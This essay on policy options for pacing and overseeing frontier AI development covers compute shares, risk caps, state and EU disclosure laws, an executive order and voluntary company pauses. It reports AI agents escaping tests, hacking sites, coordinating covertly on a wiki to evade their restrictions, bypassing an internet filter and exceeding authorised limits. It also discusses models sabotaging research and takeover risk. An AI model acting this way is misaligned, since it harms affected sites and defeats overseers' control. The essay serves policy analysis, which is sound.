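The proposals so far involve judging one model or one emergency at a time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options for limiting how fast the whole American AI industry advances. The group, which forecasts AI progress, developed them in about a week and calls them tentative. It would start with the simplest option and move toward rules that could work better but take longer to set up.

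The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models used only inside the company. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. The pause would not stop all progress, because companies might prepare data for later training runs and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. The group treats the pause as a stopgap until other rules are ready.

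Companies could then resume training if they reserved minimum shares of their computing power for other uses, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Serving customers would keep revenue coming in, but it would open a loophole, because a customer could use a model to generate training data and sell it back. Companies would therefore have to stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on their customers' data.

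The safety share is harder to police. Much research makes a model both safer and more capable, and a regulator knows less than the company about what an experiment is for. The group would require companies to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions, so that the regulator wouldn't have to judge each experiment's purpose. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve its models would then pay for all the research and give its competitors the benefits. The group would start this share at about 5%, low enough that misuse would do little harm, and raise it once the publication rules worked.

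As an alternative to these shares, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after its training ends. This would delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or to train the next model to serve its own aims. The public would also probably use new models before the company's researchers did. The rule would slow development only a little if AI turns out to be a poor researcher, and most if it turns out to be a good one, so people on both sides of the debate about recursive self-improvement could accept it. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research.

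The group would prefer a cap on risk if the government could run it well. Independent assessors with access like an employee's would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and forbid the company to exceed a limit. A company with safer methods could move faster under this cap, whereas fixed shares of computing power would slow careful and careless companies alike. Most of the extra time from fixed shares would also come early, when models were still fairly weak and the time was least valuable.

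But a risk estimate depends on judgement, so companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, and a government could use inflated ones to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares are cruder but harder to abuse, because an auditor can measure them and they apply equally to every company.

### What a 1% monthly risk adds up to

The group illustrates the risk cap with made-up numbers. It assumes that at full speed the industry would take 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, with a 75% chance of a takeover. It also assumes that the risk cap could cut this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that averages roughly 1% risk per company per month.

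Each company has a 99% chance of getting through a month without a takeover. If the companies' risks are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.99³, or about 97%. Over a year, three companies each have to get through 12 months, and the chance of that is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%. The chance of a takeover within the year is therefore about 30%.

| Time at 1% per company per month | One company | Three companies |
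|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 3% |
| 12 months | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |

The 18-month figure for three companies matches the group's 40%, but the 30-month figure shows a problem with any monthly limit. Pacing is supposed to make the transition last longer, and if each company ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, the total risk would reach 60%. Keeping it at 40% over that time would require a monthly limit of about 0.57% per company. Slowing down therefore reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls by more than enough to offset the extra months.

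The group admits that a 1% monthly risk is enormously high, about 14,000 times the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It also expects that companies would struggle to get the risk even that low.

### Anthropic's own restraint and its interests

Amodei's waiting period resembles the nine-month rule but lasts only 60 to 90 days, and it exempts safety work. If every generation had to wait 90 days, a company could use one model to build the next at most about four times a year, however fast its models worked. A 60-day wait would allow about six. A company might still avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, so the agency would have to add the steps together.

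Anthropic's own 14-day version, which has the same exemption, would allow up to 26 generations a year. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to impose, and he concedes that the gap is large.

The training delay is a larger concession. It will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it if unsatisfied with its progress by January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company is moving more than 100 people into security, alignment and related work, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. But its smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

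Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

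Anthropic has a large financial stake in what Congress decides. Its initial public offering on 19 November 2026 raised a record $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, though the announcement may not have caused the rise. A ban or a long pause would threaten Anthropic's business, but a waiting period that bound every frontier company would let it slow down without falling behind its rivals. That is a good argument for legislation, since companies shouldn't lose ground for being careful, but it is also a reason to check Amodei's proposals against what his company does in Washington.

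Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks Anthropic's record on federal legislation does not match Amodei's essay. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. The essay calls for nearly the opposite, with broader blocking powers and room for states to go further. As a test, Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

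### Would the largest companies write the rules?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In his view, Anthropic is using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily meet, which would shut out start-ups and freely available models. Sacks calls the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicts long queues of models awaiting approval.

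Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic has favoured often exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models, so they would slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. Kahn adds that food safety rules have not stopped San Francisco from having more than 3,000 restaurants. The exemptions answer the charge for companies that stay small. But Khan observes, in reviewing OpenAI's framework, that a start-up would face the full cost of audits and evaluations just as it began to compete with the leaders. How much the rules protect the leaders depends on where the law sets its thresholds and who pays for the tests.

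Exemptions would not stop large companies from influencing the tests. Khan thinks whoever designs the measurements will have more lasting influence than whoever drafts the statute. Under OpenAI's framework, the federal centre would develop its methods with the companies, using data they supply. Khan would let the companies contribute but require the government to publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. State legislation gives some support to the worry about company influence. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest state bills on AI failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law.

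Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has a different objection to a licensing body. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that no single body could cover all the risks of such a general technology, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. Amodei's June proposal partly meets this objection by limiting the blocking power to four named dangers and calling for protection against favouritism. The limit makes the job manageable, but it would not stop a president from appointing a regulator who favoured one company. To make that harder, a statute would need rules on appointments, published reasons and appeals.

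### Would slowing down remove the danger?

Supporters of a ban object that a superintelligence delayed by two years could be just as uncontrollable. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that case-by-case approval will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

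Amodei argues that if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, they could use the time to greatly reduce the risk, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Current models offer them a great deal of evidence about how alignment succeeds and fails. His argument is plausible, but it depends on companies spending the time on safety, which a waiting period would not make them do. Requiring them to devote a share of their computing power to safety research would come closer, although it could not guarantee that the research succeeded.

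Westover and Sheffield's objection is harder to answer, because it applies to any rule that relies on judging a model, including the risk cap their own organisation prefers. It applies much less to minimum shares of computing power and to the nine-month rule, which an authority could enforce without knowing how dangerous any model was. A legislature that doubted the tests could still use these rules to slow development while scientists worked on better tests. But the rules only limit how fast development goes, and someone would eventually have to decide whether to let a company build a superintelligence.

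## The case for disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties

No authority has the evidence to make that decision today, so supporters of disclosure would begin with a more modest law. Developers would have to reveal what they are building and how they manage its risks, let outsiders check their claims, and report what goes wrong. Officials could write technical standards later, when they knew enough to do it well.

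Lawmakers can draft disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties without knowing much about the models. For example, they can order a company to publish the test it uses to check its models for dangerous hacking skills without deciding which test is best. If they wrote a poor test into a licensing law, companies would have to keep passing it until the legislature amended the statute, even after researchers had found a better one.

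Incident reports would supply some of the missing evidence. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as any event that caused or could have caused harm, which includes near misses such as an agent that escapes a test but does no damage. Near misses are especially valuable because, if losing control of a superintelligence would be permanent, regulators need to learn how to prevent it before it happens.

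### How American states settled on disclosure

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have applied to training runs that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before starting one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down completely. The bill would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or to use it for much beyond training and testing.

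Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. He then commissioned a report from a group of experts. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says the experts' report strongly emphasised transparency, which may have encouraged Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, to try again with a disclosure bill. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety law.

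New York's legislature also started with a stricter bill. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced much of the text with California's and removed the bar on deployment.

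Hochul's complaint is also the basic argument for disclosure. A company can't obey a rule against unreasonable risk if nobody knows which risks are unreasonable. Courts can judge whether drivers and doctors took unreasonable risks because they have long experience of what careful ones do. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier models. Published safety plans and incident reports would begin to provide it, and a legislature could then restore the rule with more confidence about what it meant.

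### What the laws require

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The statute, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

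The company must also comply with its framework, so breaking a published promise breaks the law. But the company decides what to promise. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that it may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. It may also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

New York's amended RAISE Act is similar to California's law but has a stronger regulator. The state's Department of Financial Services will enforce it and has broad power to write rules. If the first incident reports revealed a common weakness in how companies contain their agents, the department might be able to act without a new statute. New York also requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger.

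Illinois's SB 315 largely follows the other two laws, but it also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from transparency toward verification. The auditor examines whether the company complies, so a developer that faithfully carried out a weak framework could pass. Companies also may not use contracts to stop covered staff from disclosing violations, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

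California has since passed two laws to build a supply of trustworthy auditors. SB 813 lets the state recognise independent organisations that evaluate AI models. It creates a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney. An earlier version would instead have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

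The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must evaluate it, keep it secure, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce systemic risks, which include cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI acting outside human control.

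| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | When they apply | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a risk framework; report incidents and internal-use risks | Since 1 January 2026; public report before each release | Training and releasing a risky model, if the company keeps to its own framework |
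| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Similar developers whose models people develop, deploy or operate in New York | Similar duties, plus registration and faster incident reports | From 1 January 2027 | The same, now that lawmakers have removed the bar on unreasonably risky models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar developers; audits only above $500 million in revenue | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Audits from 2028 | The same, even after a critical audit |
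| California SB 813 | Evaluators that seek state recognition | Meet standards of expertise and method | From 1 January 2027 | Developers may decline evaluation |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Meet the registry's standards | When auditors work, whatever the stage of the model | Developers need not hire an auditor |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Training and release without prior approval; much research before market placement |

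### Duties before a model is finished or released

In the EU, the imaginary company would have to notify the European Commission early of its planned run of 5 × 10^26 operations. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to do so after it meets the threshold or learns that it will. A company has to reserve chips months ahead for such a run, so it would normally know before training began. But the Commission would learn only that a large model was coming, and the company would not need permission to start.

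The other European duties are less certain at this stage. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service, yet Article 55 requires providers to address risks from a model's development. The Commission tried to reconcile these provisions in its July 2025 guidelines, which define a model's life cycle as starting with its large pretraining run. On that reading, a company that plans to sell its model in Europe has to manage the risks from the start of training.

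A company that plans to keep its model in-house has a better argument for exemption. The European Commission defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. If the imaginary company used its new model only to design a successor and never offered it to anyone, it could claim that it was not a provider of that model. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty.

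California's SB 53 is clearer on internal use, although it demands less overall. It defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing or using a model, so a developer is still covered if it keeps the model private. The developer's framework must cover internal use. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

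The public would learn much less than the state. According to a California Legislature analysis, a developer has to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model. If the imaginary company spent a year using a private model to automate its research, officials might read about the dangers in its summaries, but the company would owe the public no report on that model. SB 53 could give officials early notice of recursive self-improvement if the company assessed the risk honestly, but it does not let the state stop the work.

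### What developers have reported

These duties had their first serious test in the incidents of summer 2026, with mixed results. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies told the Commission about their hacking incidents before going public. OpenAI also filed a formal report on the most serious case, the attack on Hugging Face.

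Outside researchers uncovered two other incidents at OpenAI. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. They stored results there, passed answers to one another and left clues for later agents. Some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*.

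The other incident involved RubyGems, an online library of software packages. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

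Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed a report on it, but a later Euractiv article says OpenAI never reported it. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, may have caused the confusion. Swissinfo quotes him confirming receipt of "an incident report" after reporters asked about the wiki, but he could have meant the one on Hugging Face. He declined to say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

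OpenAI may have judged that the two smaller incidents were not serious enough to report, as Euractiv suggests. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Thousands of agents writing on a little-used wiki do not fit easily into any of these categories. But a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know about this incident, because the agents cooperated for seven weeks in a way their developer had not intended.

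SB 53 has a similar gap. Developers must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them outside a test to defeat their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers could close much of the gap by adopting Wei and Heim's broader definition of an incident. Regulators would then receive many more unimportant reports and would need enough staff to find the important ones.

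These months alone are not a fair test of the EU law, because the Commission could not enforce the reporting duty until 2 August. There has been some progress since. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had reviewed companies' voluntary practices and found no information about a framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI announced one meant to speed up reporting, and disclosed further cases of misbehaving models. It did so days after outsiders exposed the RubyGems incident, so publicity may have contributed as much as the law.

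### The first information requests

Supporters of disclosure also want officials to be able to demand information that companies leave out. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, used this power within weeks of receiving it. Andreas Mätzler, who represents AI providers in their dealings with the office, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so 24 August is more likely.

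Most of these letters, which went to more than 30 companies, were about copyright and training data and had little to do with catastrophic risk. Developers of some of the most advanced models received a separate set about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

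In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacking incidents. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. A binding duty adds a penalty to a promise of openness, because a company that answers such a request with incomplete or misleading information can be fined.

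The requests also started an argument about what the Act covers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, says the Act plainly does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official agreed about testing, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the European market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute likewise rejects any reading that leaves an escaped agent in a "regulatory black hole".

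Under the official's position, the Commission could punish an escape but not weak containment that had yet to fail. This is a poor fit for superintelligence, because regulators might have no chance to act after the first serious escape. If the courts agree with Scannell, the gap would be larger. Lagodinsky has said that the Act would then need updating, because he thinks the risk arises when the technology exists, not when a company puts it on sale.

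### Whether disclosure stops anything

Critics object that a company could obey all these disclosure duties and still build a system it can't control. If the imaginary company's framework set no limit on what it would train, the company could notify the Commission, send California its summaries, pass its Illinois audit and continue training.

The objection is strongest against the American state laws. SB 53 restrains a company only where the company's own framework does. The EU Act goes further by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. Article 93 also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine one that refuses, although Scannell says the AI Office can only impose fines and cannot keep a model off the European market. A fine might not change a very rich company's behavior, and none of these powers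 requires a provider to get the Commission's approval before training or releasing a model.

Supporters reply that disclosure prepares the way for stricter rules. A licensing authority would need trained examiners, secure access to models and a record of past failures, and it could not assemble these during an emergency. Some of this already exists in Europe. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces rules that took effect on 10 August 2026. They set out how providers must give the Commission technical access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who might have told it about RubyGems before outside researchers did.

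The summer's reports have already improved the debate over stricter rules, because lawmakers can now redraft the European exclusion for research and testing with specific cases in mind.

However, institutions that collect disclosures may not learn what a licensing authority would need to know. Years of checking whether companies follow their own frameworks do not teach an auditor to judge whether a model is controllable. The Commission's technical evaluations are better preparation because its experts can examine the models directly. A state that plans to license developers later would benefit from giving its auditors similar access now.

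Disclosure laws do not reliably lead to stricter ones. California has added rules for auditors since SB 53, and Illinois copied other states' duties and made audits compulsory, but New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky models. Congress could still override all three states. Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, and developers may finish several generations of models before then.

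A legislature worried about delay could write the next step into the disclosure law. Hawley's bill does this by setting a 360-day deadline for a plan for permanent oversight. SB 53 has a weaker provision, which requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. Those updates could bring more companies under the law but would not add to each company's duties.

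## The case against mandatory approval

Some people do not want disclosure laws to lead to licensing. They would let developers release models without permission and would rely on existing law and the companies' own commitments, adding rules only once someone has shown a specific harm.

### The cost of delay

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, made the economic argument on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, said more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He called the benefits "already tangible" and said many of the gravest risks "remain speculative". He also warned that China would keep building AI. Castro wants safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside development, with more support from Congress.

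Castro was arguing against a ban and an open-ended pause. Licensing would be less burdensome because each delay would end, but it would still delay every model it covered, including the harmless ones.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that reviewing a model costs the public $5 billion in delayed benefits, a dangerous model would do $1 trillion of damage, and the review catches half of all dangerous models. The review is then worth its cost only if more than 1% of models are dangerous. Nobody has measured that share or the catch rate, so an opponent of licensing can reasonably say that the regulator would be guessing. Someone who fears extinction would replace the $1 trillion with a far larger figure, and then almost any probability of danger would justify the review. Opponents distrust this reasoning because it could justify almost any restriction.

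There is more evidence of the risk now than when opponents of mandatory approval first called it speculative. In May 2025, Sacks said that AI growing beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but that people were hyping it to a level "that there's simply no evidence for". The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have since provided some evidence, though not of a permanent loss of control.

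Delay can also make people less safe. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps hospitals repair them and criminals exploit them. If criminals already have a similar model, holding back the new one mainly hurts the hospitals. Sacks says that the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration take years to approve new products, and an AI regulator that slow would leave defenders with outdated tools. But a regulator could avoid much of this harm by giving defenders access during the review.

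### What officials know

Developers work with their models every day, while officials may see one for only a few weeks. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, warns that legislators who treat AI as a fixed technology will write definitions that do not fit later models. He points to bills in Utah and Washington state that would make companion chatbots remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are talking to AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders would work, and users might learn to ignore them and more important warnings too. He wants AI laws to require data on their effects and to expire unless lawmakers renew them.

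Frazier would have governments intervene on frontier models only for "proven, empirical risks". That standard is sensible for chatbot reminders, where lawmakers can correct a mistake, but poor for a permanent loss of control, which nobody could prove in advance except by pointing to near misses. Officials' ignorance is also a weaker argument against mandatory approval when the developer is ignorant too, as OpenAI was in July.

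Opponents also fear how officials would use the power to refuse approval. A president could hold up the models of a company he disliked, or the largest developers could capture the regulator and use a slowdown to form a cartel, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts.

### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration shares many of these objections. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says that government should partner with innovators and not "stifle them". On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the accompanying Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary alternative to licensing.

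The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and they could include operators of critical infrastructure, who would get a chance to repair their systems before the public got the model.

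A developer may decline any of this without penalty. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. That could be enough to persuade a company that sells to the government to take part, though it would matter less to other companies.

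The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The criteria are narrow for controlling superintelligence because they concern only hacking. A model that was excellent at automating AI research but poor at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days for review are also counted back from a planned release, so a company that kept its model in-house would have no date to count from.

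Outsiders cannot check whether the arrangement works. Agencies finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish it, according to Semafor. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The White House could publish the rules for taking part and still keep the tests secret, which stops companies from training models to pass them.

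Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot cite the early-access scheme as authority to demand licences. The clause does not forbid licensing under another law, and it does not restrain Congress, because an executive order instructs only the executive branch. If Congress passed a licensing statute, agencies would have to follow it. Trump could veto such a bill, but he has that power without the order. The Congressional Research Service treats mandatory testing before release as an option for Congress.

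The clause also doesn't protect developers from powers that agencies already have. Under Section 5, agencies keep those powers, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to suspend access to Anthropic's most capable models in June. Opponents of licensing fear this kind of discretion, but a licensing statute with published criteria and a right of appeal might protect companies from it better than they are protected now.

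### The White House Accord

Companies are asked to do more under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

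The one-page Accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. These controls start during training, earlier than many binding rules apply. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the Accord doesn't appoint an auditor or specify how to test a model.

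Nobody can enforce the Accord because it has no statute, supervising agency or penalty for a breach. Its wording would also make a breach hard to prove. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. They use "will" when they promise to meet regularly. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports a firmer commitment, in which the signatories pledged that their companies would adopt the framework. Even that is only a promise, and Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

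If a company falsely told customers or investors that it had carried out the controls, regulators or shareholders could sue it under older laws against deception in business. A company could avoid such lawsuits by making no claims about its compliance.

The regular meetings also carry a legal risk. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need a statute that allows it. The Accord says only that it may make sense to turn its measures into law "over time". President Joe Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments in 2023, and three years later Congress had not made them binding.

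### Targeted measures in Britain

The British government has also avoided a general approval law, though it is less hostile to regulation. In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the Conservative government argued that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields, such as medicine and finance. It warned that rigid legal requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced them. Its ministers still say that most AI should be regulated where people use it. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only by agreement with developers, as Levi and colleagues note.

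Regulating AI where people use it makes sense for a program that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator can recognize a dangerous misdiagnosis. But no medical or financial regulator is responsible for a model that a company uses only to build the next model.

### Whether companies restrain themselves

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence for relying on voluntary restraint. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) aimed at preparing its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

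The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped a training run after the agent being trained got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

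Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This is stronger evidence of restraint than the pauses, which followed security incidents, because OpenAI gave up a product before any customer had used it.

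OpenAI still decided for itself what to pause, which test results mattered and when to resume. It was also under unusual scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face. The public mostly hears about restraint when a company announces it. A company that got equally bad results and released its model anyway would have a strong incentive not to disclose them, so a list of known pauses cannot show how often companies choose caution.

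In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself, and removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, that exception could apply most of the time.

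Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run anyway. A company may pause without having pledged to, and it may also break a pledge it has made. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, pointed out in 2025 that the frontier companies never agreed on which safeguards would be sufficient or who would judge them, so even a company that keeps its pledge can interpret it generously.

Pausing AI development will probably become more expensive. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. It would therefore owe roughly $414 billion even during a pause. It could still use the computers to serve customers, but customers might leave if a rival kept improving its models.

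Voluntary restraint also has to hold at every company. If each of five frontier developers had a 90% chance of keeping its commitments through a dangerous period, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would keep them would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The real figure could be lower, since one company that broke its commitments would put pressure on the rest. Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that one company abandoning its commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

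### What existing law reaches

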